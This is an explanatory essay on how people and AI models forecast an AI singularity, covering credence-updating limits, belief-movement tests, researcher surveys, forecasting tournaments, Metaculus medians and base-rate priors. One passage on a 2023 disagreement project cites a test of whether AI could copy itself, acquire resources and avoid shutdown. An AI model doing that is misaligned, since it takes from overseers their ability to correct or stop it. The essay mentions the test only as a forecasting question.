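The same averaging limits how likely she is to end up nearly certain. Imagine that she stops updating the first time she reaches 90%, and that this happens with probability q. Her other possible final credences can't be below zero, so the average of all of them is at least q × 90%. That average has to be 10%, so q is at most 10/90, or about 11%. The general limit is the present credence divided by the target:

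| Credence now | Highest chance of ever reaching 50% | Highest chance of ever reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% |

The limit also works in the other direction, so a believer at 90% should see at most an 11% chance of ever dropping to 10%. It constrains what people should expect, so it doesn't prove that anyone who went from 10% to 90% made a mistake. But a reader at 10% who fully expects another decade of AI news to make her a believer should revise either her credence or her forecast now.

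The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this reasoning to criticise a pattern he noticed in others and himself after the release of GPT-4. People try a new model, find it impressive and become much more worried that AI will destroy humanity. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but people who had already expected rapid progress should have been about as worried beforehand.

In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, so her overall estimate should already be 42%. But GPT-6 doesn't feel real to her yet, so she guesses 20% for the scary smart case, and her overall estimate is 18%. She is willing to agree in advance that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because she expects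 to value the ticket at $20. When GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, she values the ticket at $50, and by her own reckoning she has lost $20.

Carlsmith found the same mistake in a report he had written, in which he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. These figures implied that once such systems had arrived, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. He realised he expected to be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

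The direction of a change can be predictable under this property. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign at one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8%. She can predict with 80% confidence that this will soon rise to 10%, because there will probably be no sign. There is a 20% chance that it will fall to zero instead, so the average remains 8%.

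Many people who think a singularity is unlikely are in a similar position. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance and a singularity 12%, as in the earlier three-step example, should expect to give a singularity 15% once AGI arrives. If she gives it 60% instead, either she has learned something surprising about the later steps or her earlier figures were wrong.

People with extreme views should think it much less likely that their credence will change substantially. Carlsmith cites Thorstad's earlier estimate of a one-in-five-million chance of AI catastrophe, though Thorstad later called it too generous and doubted that such estimates are methodologically sound. Someone who held that estimate should see at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of their credence ever reaching 0.2%. Someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster should see at most a 1% chance of their credence ever falling to 99%.

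If someone expects her credence to rise, her current credence may be too low, or her future one may be too high. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a fear of flying, who knows that a crash will seem far more likely to her once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than his present self, because his future self will have seen more. That seems right when what he will have seen is new measurements. But stories often affect people more the way boarding the plane does, because imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, as it did in John Carroll's election experiment. A reader who expects the next film about AI to frighten her into a higher estimate should plan to resist that increase.

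People can also apply the limit too rigidly. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% more reasonable may have been wrong last year. Carlsmith advises such people to say "oops" and move fully to the better figure. He also doubts that most small probabilities people give are based on worked-out expectations. For example, a person asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰. The second number is ten billion times higher, but the change shows only that she made up both.

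### Measuring how far a credence moves

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence a person saw. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty at a credence p as p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

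The proof takes two lines. If p is today's credence and q is tomorrow's, and E stands for an expected value, then E[q] = p, so:

expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

Once everyone knows the answer, the credence is 0 or 1 and no uncertainty remains. The total expected movement from a starting credence p, measured in squared changes, is therefore p(1 − p), or 0.09 for a credence of 10%. For example, if a reader learns the answer all at once, her credence has a 10% chance of rising by 0.9 (0.81 when squared) and a 90% chance of falling by 0.1 (0.01 when squared), which averages 0.09.

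A reader who alternates between exciting and sceptical articles might move her credence in a singularity from 10% to 30%, 15%, 40% and then 20%. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.0225, 0.0625 and 0.04, which add up to 0.165. That is already almost twice the total expected by the time the question is settled, and she is less certain than when she began.

One such path is not enough to show that her credences are incoherent, because 0.09 is an average over all the paths she might have taken. If a singularity arrives, her credence has to rise from 10% to 100%, and a single jump of that size adds 0.81 to the total. An average of 0.09 allows a total of 0.165 or more up to 55% of the time. To reject coherence at the usual 5% level, the total from one path would have to reach 1.8, or about 1.64 with a tighter bound, which is roughly ten times her total.

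Too little movement in one path proves even less. A reader who climbs from 50% to 100% in fifty one-point steps has a total movement of 0.005, compared with an average of 0.25 from a 50% start, but coherent forecasters sometimes follow such a path. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Each day without a gaffe makes his victory slightly more likely, so if he never makes one, a well-informed observer's credence rises gradually to certainty. A singularity believer whose confidence has risen slowly for years could say that the same has happened to her.

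The test becomes useful with many questions and many people. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and updated their probabilities. The volunteers' credences moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain this. People whose credences moved too much in one half of the year tended to do the same in the other half, which looks like a lasting habit. Prices on a large sports betting market moved only about 5% too much, and a website's algorithmic predictions of baseball games moved about 7% too little.

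Augenblick and Rabin would expect excess movement from people who overreact to new information or forget what they knew before. People who follow AI news plausibly do the same, but nobody can run the test on the singularity question alone, because it is one question without an answer yet. The test also fails for people who give only an expected date, because it requires knowing how uncertain they are. A forecaster whose expected date for AGI moves from 2035 to 2050 and back may be coherent if she thought the possible dates were spread over centuries.

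### When a large jump is right

A credence can change quickly without violating any of these limits. Mark Xu uses his own name as an example. Before he introduces himself, a stranger might give one-in-a-million odds that he is called Mark Xu. Afterwards, the stranger would probably bet at 20 to 1 that the name is on his driving licence. The introduction therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, and the stranger is right to accept it. Looking up a capital city or watching someone juggle can be just as decisive, so strong evidence is common.

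Someone's statement of their own name is strong evidence because hardly anyone with a different name would have said it. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's argument, imagines asking a man whether he is evil and being told no. Nearly everyone would say no, evil or not, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of less than 2. A singularity story is closer to this denial than to the introduction, because people would tell it even if no singularity were coming, which limits how strong it can be as evidence.

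Xu's example is also about moving from nearly zero to fairly sure, which is much easier than moving from fairly sure to nearly certain. After the introduction, the stranger's remaining doubt is mostly about nicknames, middle names and jokes. Hearing Xu repeat his name to ten more people does little to reduce that doubt, because he would repeat a nickname too. To get from 95% to 99.9997%, the stranger would need a different kind of evidence, such as the licence itself.

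Strong evidence for a singularity might be a published measurement, checked by outsiders, showing that each generation of AI sped up research by more than the one before. Suppose the chance of seeing this within five years is 50% if a singularity is coming and 0.5% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 100, so a reader with a credence of 10% should go straight to 92% on seeing it. This jump is within the martingale limit because she would have given the measurement only about a 5% chance of appearing beforehand. A fast update is wrong when the evidence is weak or when she has already counted it.

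In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. They didn't study AI forecasts, but if the pattern holds there, readers will adjust their credence too much in response to a steady stream of stories and too little in response to a good measurement.

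### Bounds from three steps

If repetition can't justify near-certainty, readers still need some idea of which credences are reasonable. The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to work this out in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* by asking how confident anyone could be about each step in Vinge's argument: human-level AI within 100 years, then rapid and repeated self-improvement, then a transformation that leaves the world unrecognisable. Each step requires the one before, so their probabilities multiply.

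| Step | Reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| Transformation of the world, given self-improvement | 20% to 90% | 30% to 80% |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

Nielsen excluded more extreme probabilities because he thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to justify them. Justifying a 1% probability of human-level AI would take a deep insight into why brains can do what computers can't, and justifying 99% would take an assurance that no unknown obstacle lay ahead. He also mentioned an experiment on overconfidence in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

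A commenter objected that this method would give a fair chance to any absurdity that people know little about, such as Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot in space. Nielsen replied that people sometimes know more than they seem to. A teapot could be circling Saturn only if somebody had smuggled it onto one of very few spacecraft, all with tight weight limits, so a tiny probability is justified. A sceptic needs comparable knowledge to justify a probability below 0.2% for the singularity, such as proof of a bottleneck that no AI could get around.

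Another commenter noticed that the bounds depend on how many steps Nielsen chose. If the last step is really two, and each gets a range of 20% to 90%, the overall range becomes 0.04% to 66%. Anyone who gives every step the same cautious range will get a lower overall range by listing more steps. Nielsen correctly answered that splitting a step can't change its probability, but the commenter's point was about the ranges. The product also leaves out routes that skip a step. A third commenter pointed out that AI could transform the world without surpassing human intelligence, because software is cheap to copy and can run fast.

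Nielsen's ranges are therefore rough, and they date from before 2011. A reader who is now certain of human-level AI would drop the first step and get 2% to 81%. His third step is also vaguer than a tenfold speed-up within five years. But the multiplication still constrains people at both extremes. A credence of 95% requires being at least 95% sure of every step, and 0.999997 requires about a one-in-a-million chance of error on each. A credence of 0.01% requires putting at least one step below 5%. A listener can ask people at either extreme which step they know that much about, and how they know it.

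## How surveys, tournaments, prediction platforms and AI forecasters absorb stories

Nielsen's bounds run from 0.2% to 73%. Pooling forecasts from many people or AI models can narrow that range, but it can also bring back the double counting that a careful reader has just removed, because the people have heard the stories and the models have been trained on them. How much double counting returns depends on the pooling procedure.

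### Asking the researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to everyone it can reach who recently published at leading AI venues (two of them at first, six since 2023) and pays people to reply. Its question on the intelligence explosion sets out the argument for a tenfold speed-up within five years and then asks: "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" Respondents pick one of five bands. AI Impacts puts most of its questions, including this one, to only a random subset of people, which is why the numbers answering it are small. Grace and colleagues give the results of the first three surveys:

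| Survey | Respondents | Answers to the explosion question | Median answer | Even chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 232 | 41–60% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 386 | 41–60% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 299 | 41–60% | 2047 |

Human-level AI here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers' expected date for it moved by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, while their answer about an intelligence explosion stayed in the same range. It seems more likely that they were responding to the progress they had seen, and had learned little about what would follow it, than that they were simply absorbing stories. Stories multiplied that year, so absorbing them should have moved both answers.

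The bands are twenty points wide, though, so large shifts in opinion may not show. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first survey, 26% of respondents called the argument quite unlikely to be correct, 24% unlikely, 21% about even, 17% likely and 12% quite likely. Half therefore chose one of the two lowest bands, which put the median on the border between "unlikely" and "about even". The median could have risen nearly twenty points by 2023 without changing the published figure.

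AI Impacts asked about events as well as an argument. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance of AI vastly better than humans within two years was 10%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called that 10% senseless, arguing that a machine that does everything better than people is already vastly better than they are. The meaning of "vastly" is debatable, but he is probably right that many respondents answered each question separately, without a consistent picture of the future.

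Small changes in wording can shift forecasts more than a year of news does. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the researchers had shown them the odds of other unlikely events.

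AI Impacts' question about an intelligence explosion has a built-in framing effect, because respondents read the case for a feedback loop, and nothing about bottlenecks, before they give their opinion. AI Impacts could easily measure this effect by showing half of them Thorstad's objections as well. Interviewers face the same problem. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which appears to report the same interviews as Field and colleagues, describes people who disliked the term "intelligence explosion" but were comfortable discussing one as if it followed naturally from automating AI research. They might not have raised the idea themselves.

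### Who replies, and where their numbers come from

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI hadn't opened it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the related concern that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The effect could be large. For example, if 30% of all researchers found the explosion argument likely, and 22% of them replied compared with 12% of everyone else, the response rate would still be 15%, but they would make up 44% of respondents.

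AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some reasons to expect a smaller bias. The survey invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, and only about 10% reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues also found that most groups responded at similar rates. These checks mostly concern demographic groups and the questions on extinction, so they support the answer about an intelligence explosion only indirectly.

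One of the checks also suggests how stories could influence the survey's results. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole sample. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as evidence that committed worriers aren't driving the result. But people who can't remember ever thinking about a subject probably base their estimates on what other people say, and their answers count as much as those of people who have studied the question for years. A question like Clarke's, about whom respondents defer to, would help distinguish between these two kinds of answers.

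A bigger sample doesn't remove errors that respondents share. With 2,778 respondents, AI Impacts can measure quite precisely what AI researchers think. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, then by the earlier formula all 2,778 responses are worth at most five independent ones as evidence of what will happen.

The most recent survey in the series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The even-chance date for human-level AI had moved earlier again, to 2042, and the date for automating every occupation was 2098. AI Impacts thinks employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented,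 because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds addresses.

Survey answers from December 2024 can't have been influenced by the letters and essays of 2026, so they are more useful as a separate source than answers collected during the excitement would be. Because they were given earlier, they also can't confirm anything those letters report about 2026.

Portfolio also describes a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A person could consistently give both answers, but the AI Impacts survey asked about this risk directly, so the 51% figure doesn't show how many researchers would have raised it themselves.

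Some newer survey figures are much weaker. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% of them said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already exists, while 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. The 26.2% represents 27 people, and even with perfect random sampling it could easily be off by eight points. Respondents who disagree about whether such AI already exists probably also interpret its definition differently.

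### Arguing for months

A tournament lets forecasters challenge one another. The best-known one on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", who had excellent records on short-range questions, and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams, with rewards for persuasive explanations. Because everyone began alone, the organisers could distinguish people's initial views from those they picked up in discussion.

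They picked up very little. At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Extinction and a singularity are different events, but many of the same stories and arguments bear on both. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* later put the tournament's estimate near 3% and left out the superforecasters' lower figure.

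Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the people who made them, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. This encourages participants to work out what a well-informed group would conclude, but it also rewards them for knowing which stories the group believes.

The institute then studied why the two sides hadn't converged. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 22 people, half sceptical about AI risk and half concerned. At the end, the median probability given for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

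The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close about one point of the twenty-point gap. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was about how fast the world changes and how much evidence an unusual claim needs.

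Each side had therefore heard the other's full case from people who believed it, and had kept roughly the same estimate. Hearing too few stories can't explain the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. This doesn't prove that anyone was stubborn, since people who start far apart should move only a little if they judge an argument to be weak evidence.

The tournament's short-range questions can be scored. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, so both groups greatly underestimated its likelihood. The institute found no sign that people who were more accurate on short-range questions favoured either side on the long-range risks.

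The Delphi method is another way to make people exchange reasons. IDM describes a study by two research groups at MIT in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in three anonymous rounds and saw others' reasoning before revising their answers. Anonymity prevents famous names from swaying participants, but a well-told argument still can. By the third round every answer reflects the others' influence, so averaging the final answers counts the most persuasive participants more than once. The first-round answers are more independent and the final ones are better informed, so publishing both would let readers compare them.

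### Asking the same experts again

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel that answers new questions at intervals. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Because the question depends on the panel's agreement, forecasters are partly predicting what their colleagues will believe, and stories could influence those beliefs even if they have no effect on AI itself.

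The experts on this panel disagree widely, which the averages don't show. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, in 2025 a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of hard math problems) by 2040 at around 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

The institute also said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If the panel had absorbed singularity stories uncritically, it should have overestimated progress instead. These results are a good reason to move the panel's AGI dates earlier, but a weaker reason to raise the chance of a singularity, because experts could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about factories and bottlenecks.

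A pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to the singularity claim. Forecasters estimated the probability that AI progress in the next few years would speed up enough to fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The forecast rose to 18% (presumably from the superforecasters' 8%) for scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

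A rise from 8% to 18% multiplies the odds by 2.5, which is the likelihood ratio the forecasters implicitly gave to a specific observation. This is much higher than the ceiling of about 1.17 for a published prediction of human-level AI. If their credences were coherent, they gave the month-long-project scenario at most a 44% chance (8/18), since a higher chance would have put their overall figure above 8%. A threefold speed-up in AI is still much less than a tenfold speed-up in technology as a whole.

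### A median that everyone can see

Metaculus, founded in 2015, is a website where anyone can forecast. For each question it publishes a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. This is useful to readers, but forecasters can also copy it very easily.

Suppose a hundred people forecast the date of AGI. Sixty copy the displayed median, 2033. The other forty have studied the question and expect AGI before 2030. The unweighted median is still 2033, because the fiftieth and fifty-first dates are both copies. A newcomer sees a hundred forecasters and a steady date, although everyone who studied the question expects AGI sooner. Giving recent forecasts more weight helps if the forty update often, but makes the problem worse if the copiers forecast last.

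Copying a crowd's median is a sensible way to get a respectable score, because the median usually beats most of the crowd's members. But forecasters who copy it add no information, as in the cascades described earlier. In an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues let participants see one another's estimates of quantities such as the population density of Switzerland. The estimates drew closer together, but the group did not become more accurate. Metaculus has two partial defences against copying, though neither helps much with a question that may stay open for decades. It often hides the community prediction when a question opens, and one of its scores compares each forecaster with the others, so copying earns almost no points.

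On 26 July 2026, the list of AGI questions on Metaculus showed a date of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The weaker standard includes a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. The stronger one includes a long adversarial Turing test and assembling a complicated model car. The table sets these dates beside the others:

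| Source | Answers from | What has to exist | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI above the 90th-percentile professional in non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2050 |
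| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 |

The dates are seventy years apart, and much of that must come from the definitions. None of them is a date for a singularity.

New AI systems have clearly moved forecast dates on Metaculus. In spring 2022, the median date for weakly general AI moved roughly a decade earlier within weeks, as Google published its language model PaLM and DeepMind published Gato, a single model that could play games, write captions and control a robot arm. A chart of the median can't show how many forecasters were reacting to those systems and how many were reacting to the change in the median itself.

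A report can have the same effect on forecasters whom others follow. On 5 November 2026 METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Daniel Kokotajlo then wrote that it seemed the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano also issued urgent warnings.

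All three were among the people Clarke's respondents most often deferred to. Cotra works at METR, and she and Christiano are married. A reader who hears from all three and then sees a community median move should mostly count this as one report, plus whatever each of them adds by examining it. The report itself deserves some weight because METR could have found no speed-up, as it did in its earlier trial with experienced programmers.

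In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thought the new dates were moving in the right direction but complained that people were making updates they should have made earlier. He asked, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" By the martingale property, anyone who had expected such a finding should have made most of the update before it appeared. He also warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and put the chance of fully automated AI research that year below 50%.

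### Pushing the average further out

Whoever runs a poll or a platform has to turn many forecasts into one. A simple average is often too cautious, and extremising corrects it by pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. One common version raises the odds to a power a greater than 1:

new odds = (pooled odds)^a

Extremising an average forecast, or pushing it away from 50%, can make it more accurate because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose five people start from even odds, find separate pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70% (odds of 7 to 3). Their average is 70%, but someone with all five pieces would multiply the odds to get (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. Extremising with a = 2.5 moves the average to 89%, which is closer. Researchers on the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, found that extremising their forecasters'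 averages made those averages more accurate.

If five forecasters each say 70% because they read the same report, their combined forecast should stay at 70%. Extremising it to 89% counts the report more than twice. If five sceptics each say 30% after reading one analyst's column, the same mistake lowers their combined forecast to 11%. Extremising assumes that forecasters know different things, which is doubtful when they have all grown up with the same stories.

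For improbable claims, extremising can even move the average in the wrong direction. Take the two experts from the earlier example, who both started at 1% and each moved to 10% on separate evidence. Together their evidence justifies 55%. Their average is 10%, and extremising with a = 2 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 81, or 1.2%. The formula lowers the average because it is below 50%, although 10% was a large move in favour of the claim for both experts. The adjustment should move the average away from the forecasters' starting probability. For a singularity, hardly anyone knows what that was, so it is safer to leave a published average unadjusted.

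### Machines that have read the stories

Asking several AI models may not avoid the problem of people copying one another, because developers train the models on much of the same public text, including decades of stories about AI.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 Metaculus questions with known answers to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated tellers, three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as 1.18 independent ones, and adding more such models could never raise that number above 1.3.

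Shared reading explains only part of that figure. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Everyone who answers a question shares its outcome, so their errors tend to be correlated. The errors of two people who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of exactly 1, even if they had read none of the same books. The human range comes from other research, and a fair comparison would need individual human forecasters' errors on these same 568 questions.

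All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and a model with that bias would probably overestimate the chance of a singularity too. They were much less accurate than the Metaculus community, with Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183 compared with the community's 0.084. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. These models are now old and newer ones may well be more accurate, but greater accuracy wouldn't by itself make them more independent of one another.

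Spiro then tested whether human forecasters had begun to copy AI models. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the community's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would give. They also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the result is inconclusive. Human errors already varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors before ChatGPT, which hints that the models learned their mistakes from people, but this comparison covers only five topics.

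*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives other reasons for caution about claims that AI forecasters match humans. Waiting for events takes too long, so researchers usually test a model on past questions while trying to limit it to what people knew at the time. Sometimes the choice of question gives away the answer. If a test written in 2025 uses only questions with known answers, and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. In one benchmark, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a similar reason. Search engines can also reveal what happened later, even when results are limited by date. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

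Two of their other warnings apply directly to stories about AI. The first is that many test questions come from sites where people have been posting forecasts for years, so a model may match the crowd by copying it. A model that gives 2032 for AGI could be repeating Metaculus, in which case a reader who consults both has only one independent forecast. The second is that models can score well by gambling. Suppose a benchmark had many questions about the 2030s, and most of the answers depended on whether a singularity was under way. A model that put all its probability on one story would finish either at the top or near the bottom, while a sensible model that spread its probability would finish somewhere in the middle. A reader who looked only at the top of the table would conclude that the winner had understood the future.

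### Forecasts without a score

The Metaculus community's score of 0.084 comes from questions that had already been settled. No forecaster, using any method, has a comparable score for a singularity. The claim is about the five years after AI starts doing nearly all research and development. Those years may not begin for decades, or at all if AI never gets that far, and a forecaster who says a singularity will never happen can't be proved right by any date.

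The outcome of a single singularity question would be only limited evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a singularity by some deadline a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If the deadline passes without one, the likelihood ratio favours the first forecaster by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. If a singularity occurs, the ratio favours the second by 5 to 1, which is still weaker evidence than a good record on twenty ordinary questions. But the persuasion tournament gives no reason to think that people with good records on ordinary questions agree about distant ones.

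The pilot question about whether six years of AI progress will happen in two is more promising, since it should have an answer within a few years. To score it, the organisers would have to fix in advance how they measure a year of progress. Otherwise, forecasters on either side could choose a measure afterwards and claim to have been right.

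## How base rates, trend models and economic tests keep stories out or let them in

Surveys and prediction platforms collect people's beliefs, which can be shaped by the stories they have absorbed. Forecasters can also use methods that don't ask for opinions, such as counting how often comparable things have happened, looking for signs of a singularity in economic statistics, or extending a measured trend. But someone still has to choose which cases are comparable, which signs to look for and which curve to fit, and stories can influence each of those choices.

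### A forecaster isolated since 1956

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what probability of AGI would be reasonable for an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956, the year the field of AI began at the Dartmouth workshop. Since then she has received only yearly reports on how much effort went into AI research, and the news that nobody has built AGI. She has never heard of I. J. Good's paper or HAL 9000.

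Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple answer. After n failed attempts and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance, as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before starting to count. By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the rule gave AGI a 1/66 chance in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is unreasonably high for such an ambitious project.

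Davidson therefore replaced the 1/2 with a much smaller first-year chance, 1/N. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is:

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually set it to 1, which makes AGI as likely as not within the first N − 1 years. His central choice for N was 300. With 70 failed years since 1956, the chance of failing again next year is 369/370, the year after that 370/371, and so on. Over twenty years:

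369/370 × 370/371 × … × 388/389 = 369/389

The chance of AGI within those twenty years is 1 − 369/389, or about 5%. Seventy years of failure have lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected a very long project isn't surprised that it is unfinished.

| First-year chance | Counting from | Chance of AGI in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 22% |
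| 1/50 | 1956 | 14% |
| 1/100 | 1956 | 11% |
| 1/300 | 1956 | 5% |
| 1/1,000 | 1956 | 1.8% |
| 1/100 | 2000 | 14% |

The last row starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable.

Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 depended on how he measured effort. It was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted the work of researchers, and 15% when he counted computing power. The last two were higher because he expected both researchers' work and computing power to grow quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. If singularity stories attract money for computers, a forecaster who counts computing power has already included that effect.

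The first-year chance matters most to the result, and stories have more room to influence it. Davidson based it partly on ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed eleven past successes, which took a median of 75 years, and got a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. But the isolated forecaster can't tell whether AGI is a feasible technology. Davidson counted it as one partly because experts considered it feasible and well-funded organisations were trying to build it, so the prior still depends on some testimony. He called his arguments for the first-year chance fairly weak and thought people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

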